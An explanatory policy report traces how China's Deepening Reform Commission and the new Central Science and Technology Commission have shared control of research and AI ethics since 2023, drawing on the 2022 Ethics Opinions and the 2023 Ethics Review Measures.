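# China's Deepening Reform Commission after the 2023 science and technology reform: who steers research ethics and AI

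## How the Deepening Reform Commission set science ethics policy before 2023

The Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission, or Deepening Reform Commission, is a Chinese Communist Party body that approves reform documents in nearly every field of domestic policy. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, chairs it. The commission approved the plan for a national committee on the ethics of science and technology in 2019, and the main policy document on research ethics, which covers AI research as well as medicine and biology, in 2021. In March 2023, the Party created a separate Central Science and Technology Commission (the Science and Technology Commission) and put the ethics committee under it, leaving it unclear how much say the older commission still has.

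### Party coordinating bodies

Two parallel hierarchies, the state and the Party, govern China. On the state side, the premier heads the State Council, the central government, which includes the ministries. The Party side has the Central Committee, its Politburo of some two dozen members and, at the top, the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. A witness before the USCC (2022), the US Congress's advisory commission on China, said that the Party leads and coordinates while the state bureaucracy administers, but conceded that this description was somewhat simplistic.

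A Party coordinating body is a leading group or commission of the Central Committee that brings Party departments and ministries together and decides policy for them to carry out. These bodies are needed because officials report upward inside their own ministry, so two ministries of equal rank have little means of making each other cooperate. *Xi's Control Room*, a 2022 study by Grünberg and Brussee for the Berlin institute MERICS, puts the number of leading groups across all levels of government in the thousands, most of them ad hoc. The central commissions are permanent and more powerful, and the study calls them "political supra-ministries".

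Hope, Johnson and colleagues write in *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* that these bodies have no legal means of enforcement and no outside oversight. Their power comes from their members' rank and their staff, not from law. According to The Diplomat (2018), a leading group is only as effective as its permanent office. Some government agencies reportedly bypassed the old leading group on foreign affairs because they saw its office, which was probably part of the foreign ministry, as too low in rank.

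On 30 June 2025 the Politburo considered regulations for coordinating bodies of this kind. *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the general demands but not the text of the regulations. The bodies should concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks, do thorough research, and propose measures that work in practice. When coordinating, they "must avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries".

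Foreign analysts have mostly debated what this means for Xi. Hope and colleagues consider two readings, that Xi is tightening control over the system or that other leaders are tying him to procedure, and find support for both in the same readout. The sentence about boundaries addresses which body decides what, but only in very general terms. A commission should leave execution to the ministries, but the readout does not cover how two commissions with overlapping fields should divide them. As of mid-2025 the Party had not published an official list of the bodies concerned, so Hope and colleagues had to use a list of ten from the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. That list includes both the Deepening Reform Commission and the Science and Technology Commission.

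### The commission, its office and its procedure

The Deepening Reform Commission dates from November 2013, when a Central Committee meeting known as the Third Plenum adopted Xi's programme of 60 areas of reform and set up a leading group to carry it out. Xi led the group, with three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee as deputies. The Chinese term literally means "small group", but MERICS (2020), in a German-language analysis, counted 43 members, the top office-holders of all the relevant policy fields, and called it a super-committee. In March 2018 the Party raised the group to a commission, along with the leading groups for the economy, foreign affairs and cyberspace. The deputies in 2021 were Premier Li Keqiang, Wang Huning and Han Zheng. Since the change of leadership in 2022 and 2023 they have been Premier Li Qiang, Wang Huning and Cai Qi. The Party has not published the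 full membership.

Wang Huning has also directed the commission's office since 2014. The office sits inside the Central Policy Research Office, the Party think tank that drafts major documents and speeches for the leadership. This arrangement fits the Communist Party of China's *中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）*, trial regulations on the Party's working bodies, under which the Party should not set up a separate standing office for a coordinating body if an existing organ can take the lead. Xinhua's *CPC issues revised regulations on its working bodies* (2025) announced a new version that December. In daily practice, a coordinating body may be little more than an office inside another organisation, so it matters which organisation hosts it.

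Six subgroups deal directly with the drafting ministries. They cover the economy and the environment, democracy and law, culture, society, Party-building, and discipline inspection. Science is not among them, and the published record does not show which subgroup handled research ethics.

Grünberg and Brussee reconstructed how a document passes through the commission. Each year the commission sets its priorities in a work plan and assigns each one to a group of ministries and Party departments. These bodies research and draft the document, and appear to report back to the commission or a subgroup along the way. Xi then chairs a full meeting, attended by the heads of the relevant agencies, which deliberates and passes the draft. He also gives a speech explaining the intention behind it, and the agencies later hold study sessions on the speech. More than three quarters of the documents that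 become public are formally issued in the names of the Central Committee and the State Council. Local reform commissions, which exist down to the county level, supervise execution and send reports up. The commission often responds with instructions that lead to further policies.

Grünberg and Brussee count 66 commission meetings between early 2014 and the eve of the Party congress of October 2022, at which the commission deliberated on 542 documents. That is about eight documents a meeting, which leaves little time to rewrite any of them, so the ministries and the commission's office presumably settle most of the substance beforehand. This is an inference from the number of documents, as no minutes are public. Grünberg and Brussee are unsure how much control the leaders get from the procedure, since the commission depends on what lower agencies choose to report and the study sessions may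 be a formality.

The legal effect of the commission's approval is also unclear. Gore (2021), in *China's Central Commission on Comprehensively Deepening Reforms*, calls the commission the clearing house for all reforms, and Grünberg and Brussee rank it above the State Council and below only the Politburo and its Standing Committee. They cite ministerial notices which suggest that a document takes effect as soon as the commission passes it, but the State Council still has to adopt the policy to give it legal form. There is usually little to enforce immediately, because over 75 percent of the documents are guidance or long-term plans that leave the details to the agencies.

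The commission publishes more than its sister bodies. Xinhua usually lists the titles of the documents it approves at a meeting, which is why outsiders can follow the ethics documents at all.

### The gene-edited babies and the Ethics Committee

The commission took up research conduct before the He Jiankui gene-editing scandal. At its first meeting under its new name, on 28 March 2018, it approved a document on integrity in scientific research, according to the readout reprinted in the newsletter Sinocism. Late that year He, a Chinese researcher, claimed to have made the first babies with edited genomes, supposedly immune to HIV. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $412,000. His offences included forging ethics approval documents, according to Asia News Network's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*.

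China's rules that touched on such work were scattered. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, a review of the regulations, finds them in departmental rules of the science ministry, the health authorities and others, but finds no law that dealt directly with editing the human germline. In the panel discussion *Research ethics*, a participant named Qiu recalled that the health ministry already had detailed rules on ethics review of biomedical research with human subjects, but that nobody had enforced them effectively. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, a paper on Chinese embryo law, the government learned from the forged forms that the review system could not cope with risky research.

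Scientific bodies, including the ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appealed for a top-level expert group, an idea that predated the scandal. *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (Wang, 2019) quotes Zhai Xiaomei, deputy director of a health ministry committee on medical ethics, as saying there had "long been calls" for one committee to supervise research as a whole.

The Deepening Reform Commission approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (the Ethics Committee) on 24 July 2019. Xinhua's readout of the meeting, *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第九次会议* (2019), lists the plan first among eleven approved documents, ahead of those on intellectual property, Chinese medicine and a heritage park for the Great Wall. The commission called for better rules, sounder governance and stricter supervision. The plan was not public, and a month later Wang still had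 no details to report. Nature's article, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, had none either.

Sources disagree about when the Ethics Committee was created. The review of germline rules dates it to October 2019, while a 2026 review, *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, dates it to 2020. The July approval covered a plan, and Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) attributes the announcement of the new body jointly to the top Party and state organs. October 2019 therefore fits the usual sequence, in which formal issue follows approval by some months. The Ethics Committee later formed three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and AI. In 2021 the legislature wrote the arrangement into the revised law on scientific and technological progress.

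The Deepening Reform Commission approved the Ethics Committee in July 2019 but did not house it. The commission's role was to lend its authority to the founding. The secretariat was in the Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry), which belongs to the State Council, and the members were institutions with their own duties in the field. The 2023 reform therefore could not have transferred the Ethics Committee from the Deepening Reform Commission to another Party commission.

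### The 2022 Ethics Opinions

The committee had no general policy document to work from until March 2022. The making of that document is the best-recorded example of how the commission works in this field, because three stages of the process are public.

On 28 July 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology released a draft for comment, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). The Deepening Reform Commission approved a text with the same title on 17 December. Xinhua's *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十三次会议* (2021) lists it as one of five documents approved at that meeting, along with texts on a unified national market, government oversight, top universities and private pensions. On 20 March 2022, three months after the commission's approval, Xinhua published the final version, the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council's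 *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), or 2022 Ethics Opinions.

The text rests on five principles for research:

- advance human wellbeing
- respect the right to life, which includes safety, privacy, dignity and informed choice
- persist in fairness and justice
- control risks rationally
- keep research open and transparent

Xi listed the same five at the December meeting. All five had already appeared as headings, in the same order, in the ministry's July draft, so on this point the ministry supplied the content and the commission endorsed it.

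Other passages did change between the draft and the final text:

| Point | Draft, July 2021 | Issued text, March 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing of the Ethics Committee | Guides and coordinates the system; "highest" body for advice, review and regulation | Guides, coordinates and promotes the system; no "highest" |
| Research that needs a review committee's approval | Work with high ethical risks to humans or laboratory animals | Work involving humans or laboratory animals |
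| List of high-risk activities | To be studied | The Ethics Committee draws it up, and such work requires registration |
| Bans on offenders | Temporary or permanent | For a certain period |
| Ethics courses in relevant degrees | Compulsory | Important |
| Party leadership | Carry out the decisions of the Central Committee and State Council | Also strengthen the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" of science |

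The changes widened review but made the penalties milder. They also removed the Ethics Committee's grand title and gave it a concrete job. It is unknown who made the changes. Any of them could have come from comments by the public or other ministries, from the commission's office, or from the two general offices that issued the text.

Two changes in wording give small clues to when the text was edited. The July draft has a line about shaping a culture of "tech for social good". In the December readout and the final text, that line also mentions mechanisms to safeguard the culture, so either the drafters had revised the text by December or they copied the meeting's wording into it afterwards. The title was still "Guiding Opinions" when the commission approved the document but became "Opinions" on publication, a change that the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and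 Emerging Technology read as a step down in authority. At least one edit therefore came after the commission's approval. Outsiders cannot check whether there were more, because the version put before the commission in December is not public. This case also counts against the idea that the commission's documents take effect at once, since institutions could hardly comply with a text they had not seen.

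AI appears three times in the 2022 Ethics Opinions, each time in a list with life sciences and medicine. Organisations that do research in these fields must set up an ethics review committee, while others do so as their situation requires. The authorities are to write norms and guidelines for the three fields, and to step up research on legislation for them between 2021 and 2025. The text has no provisions specific to AI and sets no limits on systems or uses. "High-risk" is defined by a list that the Ethics Committee draws up later. The document treats AI as one more kind of research that a committee at a university or company should review before work begins.

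Under the Opinions, the Ethics Committee guides and coordinates the national system and receives regular reports from ministries and local governments on how they supervise it. The science ministry runs the committee's secretariat. The member institutions write norms and oversee research in their own fields, and the universities, hospitals and companies that do the research are mainly responsible for reviewing it. The issued text does not mention the Deepening Reform Commission. The commission has no role in running the system and gets no reports under it, although it may well have received some through its own channels. Readers of the Opinions can learn of the commission's involvement only from the Xinhua readout of December 2021.

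China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Norms of Science and Technology* (2022) called the document the country's first national-level guidance on the subject. According to Library Learning Space's (2022) summary of a Nature report, researchers mostly welcomed it as the strongest warning yet against editing embryos, though some doubted that it would stop the practice.

Other bodies could approve more detailed rules. On 18 February 2023, weeks before the reform, four government agencies issued the National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), which governs ethics review of life science and medical research involving humans. According to their notice, the Ethics Committee passed the rules with the State Council's consent. The notice does not mention the Deepening Reform Commission. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), issued that September by ten bodies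 with the ministry listed first, set trial rules for ethics review across all of science. According to the notice for those rules, the Science and Technology Commission approved them.

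## What the 2023 reform changed

On 16 March 2023, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the plan that created the Science and Technology Commission, and Xinhua published the full text. The plan contains nineteen reforms, most of them unrelated to science, such as a new financial regulator and a 5 percent cut in the staff of central ministries. The new commission is the third item and the restructuring of the science ministry is the seventh. Only one sentence concerns research ethics, and the plan does not mention AI.

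The leadership's stated reasons for the reform concerned technological competition and had little to do with ethics. Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* quotes Xiao Jie, an outgoing member of the State Council, who justified the ministry's restructuring by the "severe situation" of "international technology competition, containment, and suppression". State media wrote of bringing policymakers closer to those who carry out policy, so that China could achieve breakthroughs in "bottleneck" technologies. The change to the Ethics Committee looks like a by-product.

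### The new commission's mandate

Under the plan, the Science and Technology Commission is a Party coordinating body with six main tasks:

- coordinate the building of the national innovation system and the reform of the science and technology system
- study and deliberate on major strategies, plans and policies for science
- resolve strategic problems that affect the field as a whole
- decide on national strategic research tasks and major projects
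- coordinate the layout of national laboratories and similar institutions
- coordinate the integration of military and civilian research

The plan abolished four leading groups to make room for the new commission. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) trace the groups' history in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*. Premier Li Keqiang chaired the State Science and Technology Leading Group, the commission's immediate predecessor. The State Leading Group for Science and Technology System Reform and Innovation System Construction, which dated from 2012, designed changes to research institutions. Liu He, a vice-premier close to Xi, had chaired it since 2018. The State Leading Group for the Medium- and Long-Term Science and Technology Development Plan worked on a fifteen-year plan that the government has never released. There is little public information about the Central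 Leading Group for National Laboratory Construction.

Apart from the laboratory group, these bodies belonged to the State Council system, so abolishing them took top-level science policy away from the premier's side of government. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian 2023) attributes the move to poor coordination between State Council ministries. Naughton and colleagues expect the new commission to do better because it is a full commission, belongs to the Party and combines tasks that several groups had shared. They add that it can issue documents in its own name, which a leading group cannot. The largest decisions are probably still made above the commission. According to *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025), the commission oversees the drafting of top-level strategies and settles disputes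 between agencies, and the Politburo Standing Committee then approves the result.

The plan does not settle how responsibility for military research is divided. It puts the new commission in charge of coordinating military and civilian research, but does not mention the Party's existing Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission or the armed forces' leading group for defence technology. Cheung nevertheless counts all three as jointly in charge of strategic science, with the new commission mostly on the civilian side. An older body can therefore keep its role in a field even when the plan assigns that field to another body.

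### A ministry as the commission's office

The restructured science ministry "as a whole" (整体) performs the duties of the Science and Technology Commission's office. The Central Financial Commission, which the same plan created, got its own office among the Party's organs. The words "as a whole" matter because the Party could have given the job to one department of the ministry, or to a Party organ such as the think tank that hosts the Deepening Reform Commission's office. The English translation by Georgetown's CSET, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, omits them.

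The ministry remains part of the State Council and did not become a Party organ. Its officials now prepare the commission's decisions as its secretariat and carry out many of them as a ministry. Cheung puts the ministry's authorised staff before the reform at 364, or more than 1,000 with its 23 affiliated bodies, and thinks it would be much larger than the offices of other Party commissions. Cheung also thinks the science minister, Yin Hejun, almost certainly heads the commission's office.

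The arrangement's main advantage is rank, because the science ministry can now write to its equals on behalf of a Party body. According to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (December 2024), the commission had already worked through the science ministry to make the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering adopt guidelines that emphasise the commission's oversight of National Key R&D Projects, which receive central government money. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules so that its projects would stay eligible.

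### What the ministry kept and what it lost

The plan leaves the ministry eleven areas of work, including basic research, national laboratories, major national projects, technology transfer, international cooperation, the training of scientists and national prizes. The list includes research integrity but not research ethics, though it ends with the open-ended "other related duties". The plan also strengthens the ministry's role in strategic planning, system reform, resource coordination, regulation and inspection.

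Other duties went elsewhere:

| Recipient | What it took over from the science ministry |
| --- | --- |
| Industry ministry | Plans and policy for high technology and its industrial use; science parks and high-tech zones; technology markets, services and intermediaries |
| National Health Commission | A share of policy on science for social development; the biotechnology development centre |
| Agriculture ministry | Plans and policy for farming and rural science; the rural technology centre |
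| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency), environment ministry and others | The remaining shares of policy on science for social development |
| Human resources ministry | Recruitment of foreign experts |
| National Natural Science Foundation | The centre for high-tech research and the centre for sustainable development (Agenda 21) |

The centres in the table manage research projects by writing the guidelines for proposals, evaluating applications and monitoring the work. The government had already tried in 2018 to take this job away from ministry officials, but according to Naughton and colleagues, the officials went on interfering in favour of their own projects and preferred researchers. Scientists had long complained about this. The biologist Rao Yi and two co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2004 that administrators without the necessary expertise controlled too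 much research money. Rao welcomed the 2023 plan as a belated adoption of their proposals.

Naughton and colleagues think the high-tech zones were probably the science ministry's most serious loss. In 2020 there were 169 zones, which produced 13.3 percent of China's GDP and whose firms accounted for 49 percent of all research spending by enterprises. The industry ministry thus gained both high-technology policy and the zones where much of that technology is developed, although by some accounts the two ministries were still arguing over the zones in mid-2023.

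### Whether the ministry came out weaker

CSET's summary of the plan lists "a weakened Ministry of Science and Technology" among its highlights. The Diplomat argued in 2023 that the commission had taken over strategic planning and that the ministry would be "relegated" to administrative work for it. According to MacroPolo, the ministry gave up managing projects but gained authority over other agencies. The Asia Society also expected the ministry to be leaner but more powerful.

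The Diplomat's account is hard to reconcile with the plan, which strengthens the ministry's planning role and leaves it in charge of national laboratories and basic research. A secretariat also does more than clerical work, because a commission of busy leaders depends on its staff for drafts. Cheung expects the ministry to formulate the strategies and plans in detail. The ministry did lose the chance to set the overall direction of science policy, but it had previously shared that role with the State Council and several leading groups.

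CSET's description of the science ministry as "weakened" is accurate for its budget and how much it controls. Naughton and colleagues reach a similar judgement on both points but stress that the ministry's core mission had become a higher priority. The ministry also lost less money than the list of transfers suggests. By their figures, the four research centres had science budgets of about 24 billion yuan in 2022. Almost 19 billion of that belonged to the two centres that moved to the National Natural Science Foundation, which the ministry still manages. The ministry's control over these projects is now indirect, but most of the money did not go to a rival ministry.

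MacroPolo's case for greater authority is better supported, though its examples all concern research funding. Agencies have an obvious reason to comply when their projects could otherwise lose central money. Research ethics also covers work that hospitals and companies fund themselves, so the ministry may not be able to direct other agencies as easily there. The ministry's new authority also depends on the commission and would shrink if the leadership lost interest in it. Cheung calls the arrangement a "double-edged sword" for the ministry because it was a major political promotion but took away some of the ministry's responsibilities and funding.

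Ahlers (2024) gives a more general reason for caution about the whole reorganisation. In *The Communist Party's Steering of China's Science, Technology, and Innovation System*, she finds that Party control over science had so far changed less in practice than on paper, and that professionals still made many decisions about the content and conduct of research. She sees the new commission mainly as a means to set priorities and direct resources to them, rather than as a change in how the system operates. Much of her evidence concerns university leadership, and her main cases date from 2021 and 2022, before the reform, so her study provides little evidence about the balance between central bodies.

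### Leadership and secrecy

The commission works almost entirely out of public view. The first public reference to it was a post on the science ministry's website on 17 July 2023, about officials studying the outcome of its first meeting, which The Diplomat dates to 10 July. The post went unnoticed until state media drew attention to it in August, according to Zheng's report for the South China Morning Post, *China's new Communist Party body to drive tech self-reliance*. The post came from a Party branch in the ministry's department of social development, and Cheung notes that it told members to study the "spirit" of the meeting together with Xi's guidance on science. There was no official announcement of the meeting, and the post did not name the commission's head or members.

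The identity of the commission's director became public fifteen months after the reform, when Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024) gave Ding Xuexiang that title in a 25 June report on his speech to scientists. Most analysts had assumed that Xi would chair the commission, including Naughton and colleagues and the Asia Society in 2023. Ding trained as a materials scientist and worked for about two decades at a research institute in Shanghai before moving into the city's science administration. He later served as Xi's chief of staff, joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2022 and became executive vice-premier in 2023.

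Ding's appointment fits a pattern of senior leaders other than Xi heading party commissions. Zheng points out in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* that Premier Li Qiang heads the new financial commission and that Cai Qi has taken over the cyberspace commission from Xi. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told the South China Morning Post that this was "delegated centralisation", in which Xi hands policymaking tasks to trusted aides but keeps all of his authority. Cheung agrees that Xi makes the final decision. Still, the Science and Technology Commission has a lower-ranking chair than the Deepening Reform Commission, which Xi continues to lead, so Ding would be in a weak position if the two commissions disagreed about a document.

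Little else has become public, and most of it came out by accident. Beijing's municipal science authorities revealed in a January 2024 report that the commission had held three plenary sessions. The natural resources ministry disclosed that its minister, Wang Guanghua, was a member. Since that ministry is not a leading science agency, Cheung infers that the membership is broad, but no full list is public. The commission also has special groups whose members and subjects are secret. Yin said in July 2024 that the commission had approved several major national projects, but Cheung could find only one in public, on mineral resources deep underground. By mid-2024, more than ten provinces had set up their own science commissions, many led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor.

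The ministry has also become harder to follow because it gave many of its departments new names that don't reflect what they do, according to MERICS's *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China's progress harder to decipher*. The Department of Basic Research, for instance, is now "Department I".

The reform made ethics policy harder to track because the Science and Technology Commission, unlike the Deepening Reform Commission, has no regular public readouts. The public learns that it approved an ethics document only if another body mentions the approval, as the ministries did in their notice for the 2023 Ethics Review Measures. A lack of public records is therefore poor evidence that the commission never dealt with a document.

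### The Ethics Committee's new status

In its one sentence on ethics, the plan puts the Ethics Committee under the leadership of the Science and Technology Commission as an "academic and professional expert committee". The committee is no longer a coordinating body of the State Council.

CSET's translation overstates the committee's loss of status because it uses "decision-making and coordinating" for both the committee's old role and the Party commissions. In the Chinese text, only the Party commissions are described as "decision-making" (决策). The Ethics Committee had been a body for deliberation and coordination (议事协调机构), so the reform did not remove a formal power to decide. It ended the committee's status as a place where government institutions coordinate with each other and redefined it as a source of expert advice.

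The 2022 Ethics Opinions had made the committee the coordinator of the national ethics system, and the plan neither repeals this role nor gives it to anyone else. In practice, the role most likely sits with the science ministry, which ran the committee's secretariat under the Opinions and now serves as the office of the commission above the committee. If so, many of the same officials may be doing the same work as before, backed by a Party commission instead of the State Council. No published source confirms this, and the plan does not mention the committee's secretariat or members.

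The Ethics Committee may have been moved simply because the plan abolished the body above it. According to Naughton and colleagues, it and the National Science and Technology Advisory Committee had both been subordinate to that body, a leading group chaired by the premier. Naughton and colleagues write that both committees now report directly to the commission, but the plan explicitly requires only the Advisory Committee to report. It places the Ethics Committee under the commission's "leadership". This may be only a difference in drafting, and the commission could in any case ask for reports whenever it wanted them.

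### The Deepening Reform Commission's part

The plan specified which bodies lost which duties, even when they were Party bodies. The office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission had to hand its work on digital planning, smart cities and data sharing to a new National Data Bureau. The Party committee responsible for central government organs lost its authority over Party work in the financial system. On the state side, the planning agency, the health commission, the civil affairs ministry and the science ministry all gave up duties.

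The reform plan mentions the Deepening Reform Commission only once and takes no duties from it. The final paragraph puts the commission in charge of coordinating the execution of the entire plan, under the Politburo Standing Committee. The commission was therefore responsible for overseeing both the creation of the Science and Technology Commission and the transfer of the science ministry's duties. Central bodies had until the end of 2023 to carry out the plan, and local ones had until the end of 2024.

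The plan took no duties from the Deepening Reform Commission, but this is weak evidence of what the leadership intended for the commission's role in research ethics. The cyberspace office had defined duties that the plan could move to another agency, while the commission's role in ethics rested only on its general authority over reform. Because the commission had no separate ethics function to remove, the plan would probably look the same whether the leadership wanted the commission to stay involved in ethics or to leave the subject to the new body.

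The two mandates overlap. Naughton and colleagues recount that in September 2022 the Deepening Reform Commission, with Xi presiding, adopted a document on the "new-style whole-of-nation system", in which the government sets a technological target and organises companies, institutes and universities to reach it. Six months later, the plan gave the science ministry the task of promoting this system and put the Science and Technology Commission in charge of coordinating reform of the science system. The plan contains no rule for deciding whether a document on research ethics counts as science policy, which belongs to the new commission, or as governance reform, which the old one can still take up.

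## Who has steered science and technology ethics since 2023

The clearest evidence that control over research ethics moved in 2023 is in the notice issued with the 2023 Ethics Review Measures, the trial rules on which research needs ethics review and how committees carry it out. Ten bodies signed the Measures on 7 September 2023. According to the notice, which names no other approving body, the Science and Technology Commission had "agreed" (同意) to them.

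The verb is vaguer than "deliberates and approves" (审议通过), which Xinhua uses for documents the Deepening Reform Commission passes at a meeting. The Science and Technology Commission may have discussed the rules in full session, or its director may have approved them on paper. Its first known meeting was in July 2023, and the rules could have been on the agenda, but no public source links them to that meeting.

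### From draft to final rules

The science ministry published a draft for comment in April 2023, weeks after the reform plan. Officials had presumably written most of it before the new commission existed. The commission's agreement is therefore evidence that the ministries needed its consent, but not much evidence of who decided the content.

The consultation left the main system in place, according to Han Kun, a Chinese law firm. One change was to the definition of research on humans. The draft, whose opening articles appear in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Reviews*, named human genes and embryos alongside human biological samples. The final definition keeps the samples but drops genes and embryos, though embryo research appears in a list of high-risk work at the end of the final text. The final text also requires researchers to obey the constitution and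 the law.

The signatories were the ministries of science, education, industry and agriculture, the National Health Commission, the Chinese academies of sciences, social sciences and engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission. The last is a military body, separate from the similarly named commission that agreed to the rules. The science ministry published the Measures on 8 October, a month after the signing, and they took effect on 1 December.

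### How ethics review works

The Measures cover research on laboratory animals and research on people, including surveys, observation and work with biological samples or personal data. They also cover research that involves neither people nor laboratory animals but may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, which would include much AI research. Finally, they cover any other research that must be reviewed under other laws.

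Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own work. They must set up a review committee if their research in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. The Measures do not define "sensitive", so an AI company could argue that it doesn't need a committee. An organisation without a suitable committee must ask another organisation's committee to do the review.

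CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) gives the procedure in English. A committee has at least seven members, including scientists, specialists in ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. The head of a project first assesses its risks and, if the rules cover it, applies to the committee with a research plan, details of funding and data sources, and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend the meeting, and a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, require changes and another review, or reject it, normally within 30 days. Appeals go back to the same committee. The committee also checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or stop them.

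For projects that involve data and algorithms, the committee has to consider whether a system's design and use are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Two members can handle a project alone if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up. In an emergency, the committee should decide within 72 hours.

Seven kinds of research need a second review by outside experts. Four are in biology and medicine, such as basic research that alters the genes of human embryos and clinical studies of brain implants. The other three concern AI, at least in part:

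- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

These categories depend on what a system is for and how it affects people, not on the model's size or general capabilities. Read literally, the second category could include most large chatbots and recommendation feeds.

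For a project on the list, the organisation's own committee gives preliminary approval. The responsible provincial department or central ministry then appoints a panel of at least five experts from outside the committee, who check whether the approval was lawful and reasonable. Two-thirds of the panel must agree. The committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion and afterwards checks on the project every six months. No panel is needed if a listed activity already requires a government permit that takes ethics into account.

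The Measures also settle much of what the reform plan left open about supervision. Article 40 puts the science ministry in charge of "overall guidance" of ethics supervision nationwide and requires it to listen to the Ethics Committee's professional and academic advice on important matters. The 2022 Ethics Opinions had made the Ethics Committee responsible for coordinating the system and for the list of high-risk research. Under the Measures, the science ministry publishes the list, which is adjusted according to "work requirements". The committee may still help write the list, but the Measures do not assign it that task.

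Provincial departments and central ministries supervise review in their own areas. Organisations register their committees and high-risk projects on the science ministry's national platform and report to it by the end of March each year. The Measures set no fines of their own, so punishment depends on other laws. Neither Party commission has any of these duties.

### Approvals before and after the reform

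The Deepening Reform Commission approved the 2022 Ethics Opinions, and the Science and Technology Commission agreed to the 2023 Ethics Review Measures. This doesn't show that the second body replaced the first, because the two documents are of different kinds. The Opinions are a central policy document that sets principles for the whole country and gives tasks to ministries. The Measures are ministerial rules that cite the Opinions as one of their legal bases. The Deepening Reform Commission deals mostly with central documents, so the Measures, which cover details such as quorums and deadlines, might never have reached it even without the reform.

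The health agencies' rules of February 2023 are a better comparison because they are also ministerial rules on ethics review, issued just before the reform.

| Document | Issued by | Approval on public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics Opinions, March 2022 | General offices of the Central Committee and the State Council | Deepening Reform Commission |
| Health research review rules, February 2023 | Four agencies | Ethics Committee, with the State Council's consent |
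| Ethics Review Measures, September 2023 | Ten bodies | Science and Technology Commission |
| AI ethics measures, March 2026 | Ten bodies | None named |

The September 2023 notice records the consent of the Science and Technology Commission, whereas the February notice recorded that of the State Council. Approval of ministerial rules therefore seems to have moved from the government to the Party. This fits the reform plan's wider shift of science policy away from the State Council. The Deepening Reform Commission had no recorded role in approval before or after the change. The September notice also no longer mentions approval by the Ethics Committee, as expected after the committee became an advisory body. This comparison rests on two documents, and the earlier one covers only medicine and life sciences.

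A new central policy document on research ethics would be a much better test of the Deepening Reform Commission's position. The Party does not appear to have published one since the reform.

### The Deepening Reform Commission's science agenda

The Deepening Reform Commission remained active in science policy after March 2023. At its first meeting after the reform, on 21 April, it approved a document on strengthening the role of companies in innovation. According to Xinhua (2023), the commission called this a key measure for "deepening reform of the science and technology system". A month earlier, the reform plan had put the Science and Technology Commission in charge of coordinating reform of that system.

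The listed agendas of the next five meetings include several more science documents:

| Meeting | Documents related to science |
| --- | --- |
| 11 July 2023 | Pilot reform of pay at universities and research institutes |
| 7 November 2023 | None on science policy; one on supervising experts who advise on public decisions |
| 19 February 2024 | Basic institutions to support innovation |
| 11 June 2024 | An open and globally competitive environment for innovation |
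| 29 August 2024 | None listed |

If The Diplomat's date is right, the Science and Technology Commission first met one day before the July meeting. The older commission was therefore still deciding how researchers should be paid after the new one had started work, so reform of the science system is not reserved for the new body.

None of the six agendas includes a document on research ethics, but this is weak evidence that the commission gave up the subject. Between March 2018 and September 2022, it took up research integrity or ethics at three of its 27 meetings. At that rate, six meetings in a row would include no such document about half the time. The ministries were also still busy carrying out the 2022 Ethics Opinions, so they had little reason to ask for another central document.

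The lists may also be incomplete. Xinhua's readout of the April 2023 meeting names seven documents and mentions no others. Its readout of the August 2024 meeting names two and adds "and other documents" (等文件). An ethics document could have been among the unnamed ones, though nothing suggests it was.

At its August meeting, the Deepening Reform Commission may also have decided which department should lead work on science and technology ethics. The Central Committee had adopted more than 300 reforms in July 2024, and the commission approved a plan that divided the important ones among Party and state departments. According to the industry ministry's explanation of its later AI rules, the July decision again called for stronger governance of science and technology ethics. The plan does not appear to be public, so it is unknown whether it assigned ethics work, or to which department.

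The August 2024 meeting, the sixth since the Party congress of 2022, appears to be the last with a public readout. The official newspaper 浙江日报 (2024) counted 72 meetings of the commission and its predecessor up to June 2024, or almost seven a year. More than two years without a readout would be a sharp break from that pace. The commission may have stopped meeting, or it may meet without publicizing it, as other Party commissions do. It could also be working mainly through its office, which can follow up on the 300 reforms without a meeting.

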